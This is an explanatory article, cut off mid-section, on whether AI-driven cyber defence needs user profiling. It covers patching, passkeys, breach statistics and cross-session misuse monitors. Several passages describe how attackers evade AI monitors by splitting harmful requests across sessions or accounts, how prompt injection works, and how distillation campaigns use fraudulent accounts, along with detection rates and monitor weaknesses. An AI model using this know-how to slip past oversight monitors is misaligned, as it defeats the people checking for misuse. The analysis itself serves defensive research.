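# Does Defensive AI Hardening Require Surveillance and Profiling of Users?

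## What is defensive AI hardening, and where does data about people enter it?

Defensive AI hardening means using an AI system to make software, networks and online services harder to attack. The system might read a program's source code and repair a flaw before a criminal finds it, or inspect the traffic that reaches a server and block anything that could crash it. The system's owner can give it a *defensive mandate*, an instruction that limits it to protecting things and forbids it to act against people.

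Much defensive work under such a mandate leaves ordinary users alone. Repairing a flaw in a web server, for example, does not involve any particular person. But some defences depend on recognising a returning device, remembering what a user did last week, or checking a passport. An AI system that runs these defences gathers data about people, nearly all of whom are not attackers.

### Hardening and action against an attacker

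CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality. It defines an attacker as a party who acts with malicious intent. Software can sometimes recognise an attack unaided because it is an event on a machine, but whether someone is an attacker depends on their intent. A thief who logs in with a stolen password produces much the same event as the account's owner, so a defender who wants to tell them apart needs information beyond the login itself.

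Published definitions of *hardening* vary in breadth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in SP 800-152, limits the term to patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services. OpenSSF's *Hardening* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, cites that definition but adopts a wider one that includes strong authentication, firewalls and intrusion detection. Hardening under NIST's definition requires no data about people, but the wider definition involves users because authentication checks who they are and intrusion detection may require examining what they do.

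A third definition is based on timing. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains D3FEND, a public catalogue of defensive techniques. MITRE's *Harden* describes hardening as raising the "opportunity cost" of breaking into a network (the time and effort an attacker could have spent elsewhere), generally before a system goes online. MITRE's *Detect* covers the separate task of identifying adversaries' access or unauthorised activity. Some hardening techniques use data about people, and some detection techniques do not. The 55 hardening techniques range from software updates and protection against ionizing radiation to biometric authentication, which recognises a user's body. The 90 detection techniques include checks on firmware and system files that need no information about any user.

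The timing condition also fits poorly with an AI system that guards a live service around the clock. Another NIST glossary entry, *proactive cyber defense*, fits better because it describes a continuous process of managing and hardening devices and networks. For such an AI system, the broad sense of hardening is the useful one. It covers anything that makes the system harder to attack, including detection, but excludes action against the attacker.

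Acting against an attacker means singling out a party and doing something to it. A service can close a person's account, report the person to the police or to other companies, or *hack back*, which means breaking into the attacker's machines. Some standard defensive tactics come close to this. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that works on space systems, lists one called *deceive*, which lures potential attackers into an environment that the defender controls or watches. NETSCOUT, a network security company, lists *evict*, which means removing adversaries from a network.

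A patch has no such target and applies to every visitor alike. The line between hardening a system and acting against a person is usually clear. Refusing a malformed request is hardening, while banning the account that sent it is action against the account holder. Making that account wait an hour before its next login falls somewhere in between. It is harder to say whether collecting data about a person already counts as acting on that person, and the definitions above do not settle it.

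### Defensive acceleration

Much of the case for making defence a main job of powerful AI comes from *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, a programme proposed by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the profit motive alone will not pick them out. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the aim as building technologies that shift the balance between offence and defence toward defence, without handing more power to central authorities or assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His reasons are partly political, since he argues that free and decentralised societies thrive where defence is easy, and expects conflict and eventually rule by the strongest where it is hard. He also suggested encouraging hardening by making the owners or operators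 of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm.

The programme covers vaccines and clean indoor air as well as computers. Applied to AI, it suggests using capable models for defence before others use them for attack. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes a school of thought that expects AI to bring massive cybersecurity challenges very soon, while the infrastructure society relies on needs much longer to adapt.

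Supporters of defensive acceleration also hope that making software harder to break will give defenders less reason to pry into people's lives in search of individual hackers. Weak defences have the opposite effect. Many sites now require a login or block visitors who use a VPN, a relay that masks where a connection comes from. Buterin rejects defence that relies on centralised control, though others dispute whether good defence is possible without surveillance.

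### A ladder of five kinds of data

The data a technique uses is a better guide to how much a defender must know about people than whether the technique is called "hardening" or "detection". Types of data can be ranked by how closely they relate to a particular person.

| Rung | Data the defence uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts about the system only | A patch |
| 2 | One event, with no history | A filter for malformed packets |
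| 3 | Events linked to one unnamed user | A counter of failed logins |
| 4 | A behavioural profile of that user | Recognition by typing rhythm |
| 5 | A named person | A passport check |

A patch replaces faulty code with corrected code. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a username but never checks the length of the input. If an attacker sends 200 bytes, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the program run their own instructions. The patch adds a length check. Whoever writes it, human or AI, needs the source code and a way to test the repair, but doesn't need data about users. Most of the hardening techniques that MITRE catalogues are of this kind, including removing code that can never run and changing a device's default password.

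A packet filter briefly inspects people's traffic. Networks carry data in small units called packets, each with a header that states details such as its length and type. The filter checks each header against the rules of the protocol and drops any packet whose stated length does not match its actual length. Related techniques in MITRE's list compare traffic with known attack signatures, or examine database queries for SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches the database as a command. Personal data may well pass through a packet filter, since a packet carries its sender's network address and perhaps a private message, but the filter can work without keeping either.

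A login counter keeps a tally of failed attempts, and once the tally passes some limit, say ten in an hour, the service slows or refuses further attempts. The tally is useful because a thousand wrong passwords in a row mean that someone is guessing, while a single one means very little. To keep it, the defender needs to file attempts under a label, which can be an account name, a network address, or a *device fingerprint*, a set of hardware, software and network traits that together single out one device. *Linking* means establishing that several events came from the same user or device, with or without knowing who that is. The resulting records are *pseudonymous data*, which are stored under a persistent label instead of a name, though someone could still trace them to a person.

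Even a tally this simple counts as watching users in the standard terminology. MITRE's *User Behavior Analysis* describes techniques that track a system's users instead of its devices or security events, and it mentions repeated login attempts from a single address as one of the patterns.

The same family includes the behavioural profile, which requires much more data. *Profiling* is the automated use of data about a person to evaluate or predict their conduct. A profile records past behaviour, as a tally does, but also includes a prediction of what the user will do next. One technique in the catalogue compares the location of each login with the user's usual locations. Another sorts employees by job title or department and looks for access that does not fit the role. Profiles can also include *behavioural biometrics*, which are measurements of how a person types, moves a mouse, touches a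 screen or walks, used by software to recognise that person. The defender must record a user's normal behaviour in order to detect anything unusual, so most of the data in a profile describes innocent behaviour.

Identity verification and attribution go furthest in identifying people. *Identity verification* means checking who a user is before granting access, usually with a document or a face scan. It applies to everyone who seeks access, even if they have done nothing wrong. In a passport check, the user photographs the document, software examines it for signs of forgery, and often a live picture of the user's face has to match the portrait. *Attribution* begins after an attack, when investigators try to establish which account, group, person or state was behind it.

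The ladder sorts defences by the data they use, regardless of what other data the service holds. For example, a shop that stores every customer's home address can patch its server without using those addresses. The ladder does not measure harm exactly, because a year-long record of everything an unnamed user read could expose more about that user than a passport check whose images the service deletes the same afternoon.

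What happens to data after collection therefore matters too. *Function creep* is the use of data for purposes beyond the one it was collected for, as when typing records gathered to catch intruders are later used to measure how hard employees work. Some AI providers offer customers *zero data retention*, a promise not to keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. Cryptography offers a different kind of protection, the *anonymous credential*, a token that proves its holder has a right or is within a limit without revealing who the holder is. A user could use one to show that she has paid for the service or has not yet reached today's quota of requests.

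### One million accounts, 100 attackers

Suppose a defensive AI protects an online service with one million accounts. Attackers hold 100 of them, and the AI has not identified them. The *base rate*, the share of monitored accounts held by attackers, is one in 10,000.

How much data the AI must gather depends heavily on the defence it runs. Patching the server adds no record about any user. The packet filter examines every packet but can discard each one afterwards. A login counter organised by account may hold as many as a million tallies, most of them zero. If the AI builds a behavioural profile for every account, 999,900 of the profiles describe people who are no threat. A passport check on every user would collect those people's documents too. The AI cannot limit collection to the 100 attackers, because it is collecting the data to find them.

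Scanning more accounts also produces more mistakes. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent users that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 per cent, a single pass over all the accounts would flag 9,999 innocent users, about a hundred for every attacker on the service.

More data does not guarantee that an attack will be detected. MITRE's *Authorization Event Thresholding* describes a technique that builds a baseline profile from a user's authorisation events (a system's decisions about whether to allow the user's requests) and looks for departures from it. The entry warns that malicious activity will not reach the alert threshold if it does not differ statistically from benign activity. An attacker patient enough to behave like a customer could therefore avoid triggering an alert.

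The data the AI needs depends on what the 100 attackers are trying to do. If all of them rely on the username flaw described above, one patch stops them, and the AI doesn't need to identify their accounts. If they are logging in with stolen passwords, the login software is working as designed and there may be nothing to patch. A rung is enough for a threat if a defence that uses only that kind of data stops the attack, or makes it so expensive that attackers give up, without shutting out the other 999,900 users. For which threats is a lower rung not enough?

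## How much hardening can be done without data about anyone?

A defender can stop a large share of attacks without holding any data about a system's users. This is done by changing the system itself so that an attack fails no matter who attempts it. The main methods are finding and patching flaws with AI, rewriting software in memory-safe languages, proving code correct, replacing passwords with passkeys, and giving each program and account only the permissions it needs.

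### Finding and fixing flaws

An AI system that looks for flaws starts from the source code. It finds places where outside input could break an assumption the programmer made, writes an input that should trigger the fault, and runs the program to check whether it does. For the username flaw in the earlier example, that input is a 200-byte name. The AI then adds the length check, confirms that the long name no longer does any damage, and reruns the program's ordinary tests in case the repair broke something else.

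DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well machines could find and patch software flaws unaided in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that used language models to work on real C and Java projects. The organisers planted 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, at an average of 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per successful task. A DARPA results page gives higher rates, 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, which fit the same counts out of 63 flaws instead of 70. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 per cent of the flaws and patched 25 per cent.

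The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, lists six in C code and 12 in Java. The systems produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a much larger effort called Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations that maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

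Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have been much slower to fix the flaws that the models find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 such projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a larger clean-up inside Anthropic.

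Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the security vendor VulnCheck is more critical of the record. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that sends out findings without human review. Of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. This figure is hard to interpret, because a flaw that maintainers patch before any attacker learns of it will never show up as exploited. But on either count of fixes, the great majority of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch.

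### Removing whole classes of flaw

Writing software in a memory-safe language prevents many flaws that would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. In C, a program can write past the end of the space it has set aside, as in the username example, or keep using memory after releasing it. Rust, a newer language, checks the length of the space before each write, and its compiler rejects any program that might use memory it has already released. If an attacker sends the 200-byte name to a Rust version of the service, the worst result is usually an error or a crash rather than the attacker's instructions running.

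About two thirds of the public vulnerability records listed on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors of these kinds, which gives a sense of how much this could remove. The share across all software is probably lower, because the list leans towards projects written in C and C++, such as the Linux kernel and LibreOffice. Rust doesn't prevent all of these errors either, since programmers can mark blocks of code as "unsafe" and escape the compiler's checks. The list includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines that Amazon wrote in Rust.

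Most of the remaining third are logic errors, which a careful rewrite of the code would reproduce. One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Another, in the chat program Rocket.Chat, let an outsider skip the login and gain an administrator's powers.

*Formal verification* can find errors like these. An engineer states in mathematical language what the program must do, for example reject any certificate that lacks a valid signature from a trusted issuer. The engineer, or an AI, then writes a proof that the code meets this requirement for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A separate program checks each step of the proof. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed such a proof in 2009.

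However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the engineer forgets to require that the program reject expired certificates, the proof can succeed while the program accepts them. A specification for a login system can require the correct password, but not that the person typing it be the account's owner.

### Passkeys and least privilege

Passkeys narrow that gap. When a user registers, her phone or computer creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on her device or in her password manager, and the service stores only the public one. At each login, the service sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The device ties each key to one web address, so if a criminal lures her to a copy of the site at a different address, it produces no signature. A thief who copies the service's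 database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

The service learns very little about a user from a passkey. It already needs some record for each account, and the passkey replaces a stored password with a public key. If the user unlocks the private key with her fingerprint or face, the fingerprint or face data stays on her device.

Older forms of two-step login are weaker because a user can read a one-time code aloud to a caller who claims to be from the bank. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, warns that such live deception often gets past traditional multi-factor login. A passkey gives the user no code to read out, but attackers can bypass it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes one group that phoned help desks, posed as employees, and asked staff to reset passwords and change login settings. Another group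 persuaded employees to authorise a malicious version of a legitimate application. A passkey would not have stopped the second attack, because the employee who approved the application was a genuine user.

*Least privilege* limits the damage once an attacker is inside. A program that resizes profile pictures doesn't need to read the payment database. If the operating system blocks that access, an attacker who takes over the program gets little beyond some pictures. Engineers can set such limits for programs without any information about users. Limits on staff accounts require a list of who does which job, but nobody has to monitor what those people do.

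A related step is to switch off features that nobody needs, which leaves attackers fewer ways in. In October 2026 Anthropic had Claude look for chances to do this in 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493 issues. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that the issues included silently disabled protections and that some findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

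There is less evidence on how many breaches least privilege prevents. Mandiant recommends it, along with administrator rights that expire, but doesn't measure the effect. Many organisations are also slow to do the work. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) looked at the cloud accounts of companies' outside suppliers and found that the suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions. Only 23 per cent of suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor login.

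### The share of breaches that code fixes can reach

Records of how breaches begin give a rough upper limit on how many breaches flawless software could prevent. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to autumn 2025, and found that software flaws were the most common way in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report that stolen credentials did not rank first. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations during 2025, and SecurityWeek gives the breakdown for those involving cloud systems.

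| How the attacker got in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | SecurityWeek on Mandiant's cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Voice phishing | not separate | 11% | 23% |
| Insider | 3% | 6% | 14% |

Verizon's first three figures exclude breaches that began with staff mistakes or insider misuse, but its insider figure is a share of all breaches.

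If every program were free of flaws, attackers would lose their way in for a little under a third of the breaches in Verizon's data. Adding phishing-resistant login could in principle raise the total to 60 per cent, by covering breaches that began with phishing or stolen credentials. The real gain would be smaller, because some phishing messages deliver malicious software instead of stealing a password, and because attackers who find one route closed will try another. For cloud systems, code fixes alone would remove the attackers' way in for at most 6 per cent of cases.

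Figures for the first step of an attack also understate the role of stolen credentials, which attackers often use once they are inside. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, stolen credentials appear in 39 per cent of "system intrusion" breaches, a category that makes up 61 per cent of Verizon's total. Passwork, another security vendor, applies the 39 per cent to all breaches. Even on the narrower reading, stolen credentials are involved in at least 24 per cent of all breaches.

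Defenders are much less protected than they could be because they patch late. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Even prompt patching can come too late. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all *zero-days*, meaning that attackers probably exploited them before a patch existed.

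AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company will allow more time for some flaws, including those in critical infrastructure, where updates are hard to install. Until those systems are updated, defenders may have to rely on detecting attacks.

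### Threats that remain when the code is correct

Even with perfect software and instant updates, four kinds of attacker would get through. The first is someone with valid stolen credentials. Passkeys make credentials much harder to steal, but a criminal can still take over an account if a help desk enrols the criminal's phone.

Insiders already have permission to use the systems they work with. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false or stolen identities, and they typically went undetected for about four months. Other attackers bribed employees or contractors for access. Least privilege limits insiders to the access their jobs require, but they can still misuse that access, as an accountant could with a company's accounts.

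Fraudsters use a service the way its designers intended. At a bank in Project Glasswing, a criminal broke into a customer's email account, made spoof phone calls, and tried to get a $1.5 million wire transfer. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. Patching the bank's software would have made no difference, because the software is designed to send money when a customer appears to ask for it. Verizon's breach statistics leave out many frauds of this type, because Verizon counts a breach only when data reaches someone unauthorised to have it.

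Finally, a customer may misuse an AI model. According to the blog jcmunera's discussion of a chapter of Verizon's report, Anthropic took action against 793 malicious actors who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. They did not need to break into Anthropic's systems, because they could ask the model for help with an attack. A model can refuse an openly harmful request without knowing who sent it, but a request to test a server for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or the server's owner. A user can also spread the work over many sessions.

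The service with one million accounts has the same problem. If the 100 attackers opened their accounts themselves, each has a valid passkey, the same permissions as any other customer, and no need to send anything the patched software would reject. Until they act, nothing in the code or the login distinguishes them from the other 999,900 users.

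## Why do some attacks show only when one user's actions are linked?

An attacker who starts to act may still escape notice, because each action can look harmless by itself. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, and the difference appears only in the user's record, for instance when it holds ten thousand clicks on one advertisement.

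Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger fraud, in which an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to them within two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which had about thirty targets, each task also looked innocent on its own.

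Many detectors examine each *session* (one continuous conversation or visit) separately, score how harmful it looks, and flag it if the score passes a limit. If an attack is spread over several sessions that each stay under the limit, counting the user's flagged sessions doesn't help, because there are none. The defender could lower the limit, but would then flag many people who do the same things for ordinary reasons. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A system administrator might ask either question as part of routine work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites the same problem as a reason to store prompts for 30 days.

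Linking lets the detector judge all the sessions under one user ID together. In the system built by Sumers and colleagues, a language model summarises each interaction, then condenses hundreds of those summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on that user's activity. Staff review the reports that the model marks as potentially harmful. Human raters compared the short summaries with the original interactions and found 96 per cent accurate enough to judge harm.

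### How Magnet adds up sessions

A summary can leave out a detail that becomes important only later. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that avoids this by keeping a checklist for each user. The paper first measures how much harm a session-by-session view can miss. In 1,080 runs with nine AI models, an average of 18.7 per cent of attempts produced a harmful result when the model received the whole task in one prompt, compared with 37.4 per cent when the work was spread over separate sessions. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise.

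Magnet depends on experts listing in advance the components needed for each known attack. A phishing attack, for example, needs a form that collects passwords and an email to send to the victims. After each session, a language model checks the AI's output and marks each component on the list as present or absent. It does not read the user's requests, because a user can give any reason for wanting something, while the output shows what the user received.

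The answers for one session form a row of ones and zeros. Magnet merges a user's rows with a logical OR, so an entry in the merged row is 1 if it is 1 in any session. It then divides the number of components present by the number the attack requires, and flags the user if the result reaches a threshold the defender has chosen.

Suppose a baking school runs a chatbot that answers questions about cakes, and the school wants to know when a user has put together the complete recipe for its signature cake. The recipe has five components, and the school flags anyone who has at least four.

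| | Sponge | Filling | Glaze | Oven times | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Session 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

No session contains more than two components, so a detector that judged each session separately would flag nothing. The merged row contains four, and the school flags the user. Session 3 repeats session 1, so it doesn't change the count. Someone who asked about the sponge fifty times would still have only one component.

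The merged row does not show why the user wanted the recipe. A keen home baker could collect four components over a year of innocent questions. Entries never go back to 0, so a long-term user can only move closer to the limit. Magnet also misses any attack whose components the experts have not written down.

Magnet needs at least the third rung on the ladder of data. It arguably reaches the fourth, because the merged row amounts to a profile, though it contains much less than a year of stored conversations.

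### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and harmless use. The material came from their own simulated attacks and from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The first detector judged each session separately. The second reduced each user's history to the 20 messages, across all sessions, that most resembled known attack components, and a language model judged those together. The third was Magnet. All three used the same language model and the same expert list.

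*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector flags. A detector can score well on one and badly on the other, so researchers often combine them in the *F1 score*, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and stays low if either is low. For the detector that judged each session separately, the F1 score is 2 × 96.2 × 44.6 ÷ 140.8, or about 61.

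Isak and Dressman report percentages, which exactly fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. The last two columns and Magnet's precision follow from that split.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
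| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement came from linking sessions at all. The compressed history caught 46 more attacks than the detector that judged each session separately. Magnet's checklist caught only five more than the compressed history, a small difference in a test of this size. In principle, the checklist has an advantage, because the compressed history holds at most 20 messages and may drop one that later matters. Mixing harmless sessions into the attackers' histories made little difference to any of the detectors.

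Magnet still missed a quarter of the attacks, and the simulated attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. Its precision was also high partly because half the test cases were attacks. It wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 3.6 per cent. At that rate, the service with one million accounts would flag about 36,000 innocent users along with 75 of its 100 attackers.

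### What a monitor gains from a longer view

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests a related question: how much better a monitor does when it can read everything so far in a single conversation. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent talks to a user and uses tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent. Others contain a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email from a stranger.

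They tested 17 monitor designs and allowed each to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. They also checked whether the first flag was timely, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The table gives the results for three designs that used Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests: recall | Split requests: timely | Prompt injection: recall |
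|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | none within the budget |
| The conversation so far | The agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |

When harmful requests were split across messages, reading the whole conversation raised recall from 78 to at least 94 per cent. But the monitor that judged the user's intent raised a timely alarm in only 17 per cent of harmful conversations, half as often as the monitor that read one message. Most of its badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The intent monitor also did little better than chance on prompt injection, because the user's requests are innocent in those attacks. The monitor that judged the agent's actions performed well on both split requests and prompt injection.

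More context therefore helps most when the monitor uses it to interpret actions, and Magnet focuses on outputs for the same reason. The benchmark is only indirect evidence for linking a user's actions, because it does not test whether joining separate sessions helps. A single AI model also wrote all of its completions and tool results.

Pramod and colleagues also wrote matching conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request at once, so no harm could follow. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of these conversations. They describe a monitor as a "surveillance mechanism" over users and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

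### From linked sessions to identified people

The defensive AI can group sessions by account label, without learning anyone's name, if each of the 100 attackers on the service works alone from one account. Isak and Dressman make this assumption, and their test covers attackers who keep to a single user ID and don't adapt to the detector.

The assumption matters because an attacker can use more than one account. If the cake enthusiast had used one account for sessions 1 and 2 and another for sessions 3 and 4, the school would have two merged rows, with two and three components, and would flag neither. To join the rows, it would need an identifier that stays the same across accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest payment instruments, device fingerprints, authentication tokens or IP addresses, but leave open which would work against an attacker who adapts.

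A defence that starts by linking a user's actions can end up identifying the user. An account label can be a random number, but a user may be able to get another one easily. Labels that are hard to replace are usually tied to something a person has few of, such as bank cards, computers or, in the strictest checks, faces. A bank card normally carries its holder's legal name. The defender also has to collect these labels from everyone, which will link accounts that innocent people keep separate on purpose, such as one for work and one for questions about an illness.

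In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, and a typical prompt could look harmless until thousands of variations of it arrived from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. In one campaign, shared payment methods helped show that the accounts were coordinated, and the metadata led to specific researchers. Anthropic then strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which affects honest applicants too. By September it was also arguing that safe access to biology with both medical and military uses would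 require information about a user's account and institution.

These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, but they show the whole process of tracing pseudonymous records to named people. Most of what Anthropic could act on came from the links between accounts rather than from the companies' individual prompts.

A defender can also link accounts by what they do, without asking who holds them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups conversations by meaning. An ordinary monitor first scores each conversation for suspicion. Software then converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and places it in a cluster with similar conversations. When a cluster contains enough mildly suspicious material from different accounts, a language model reads the relevant conversations together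 and decides whether they form one attack.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor caught between 81 and 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused about 2 to 3 per cent of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75 per cent at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the first monitor caught 66 per cent and the second 55 per cent, at a lower false positive rate. The service with one million accounts has about ten thousand innocent users for every attacker, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

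In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used real chat traffic to study distillation campaigns under a similar restriction, with monitors that could see only users' questions. Monitors that examined each account alone caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts moving towards the same topics caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. However, Khilar found no usable detector when attackers held 2.5 per cent of the accounts or fewer, and on the service in the example they hold 0.01 per cent.

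Coordinated attacks are hard to identify because innocent people also act in groups. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may test a model from several accounts at once. When Khilar simulated harmless testing of this kind, it set off the monitor in about four weeks out of five, as often as real distillation did. Reading what users wrote worked much better once some of the accounts were linked by other means. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found nearly all the others, though under favourable conditions that included knowing the campaign's size. Content can thus extend links based on payment or device data, but it is a poor replacement for them when attackers are rare.

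Better analysis of the same records cannot fully remove this difficulty. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defender cannot tell from a service's logs alone whether separate accounts serve one attacker, because accounts that share their answers can produce the same logs as accounts that don't. The defender needs more than the logs, but stronger identity checks are only one option, alongside costs for new accounts and control over how people can use the outputs.

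The alternatives differ in how much they reveal about users. Restricting what an AI's output can do, for example by running generated code only in a closed test environment, doesn't require knowing who asked for it. An anonymous credential could limit how many accounts a person opens without revealing their name. A deposit on each new account would make 100 accounts a hundred times as expensive as one, but paying it by card would reveal the customer's name.

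## How do device fingerprints and behavioural biometrics recognise people, and do they catch attackers?

Defenders who want to link one attacker's accounts need an identifier that is hard to change. Device fingerprints and typing rhythms appeal to them because a service can collect both without asking the user to do anything. Under good conditions, they recognise a returning device or person fairly well. But neither measures intent, and when only one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, nearly everyone they flag will be innocent.

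### How traits add up to a fingerprint

When a browser loads a page, the site can learn the browser version, screen size, time zone and installed fonts. In a method called canvas fingerprinting, the site also has the browser draw a test picture. Differences in fonts, software and graphics hardware change some of the pixels. Each of these traits is common, but the combination may belong to a single device.

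Information theory measures in bits how far each trait narrows the search. If a fraction *p* of devices have a trait, seeing it provides −log₂(*p*) bits. A trait shared by half of all devices provides 1 bit, one shared by a quarter provides 2, and one shared by a thousandth provides about 10. Each bit halves the number of devices that still fit. It takes about 20 bits to single out one account in a million, and about 33 to single out one person on Earth.

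The bits from different traits add up only if the traits are independent. Suppose half of all devices run Windows (1 bit) and a quarter have a font that comes only with Windows (2 bits). Every device with the font also runs Windows, so a quarter of all devices have both traits, and together the traits provide 2 bits. Adding the bits would wrongly give 3, or one device in eight.

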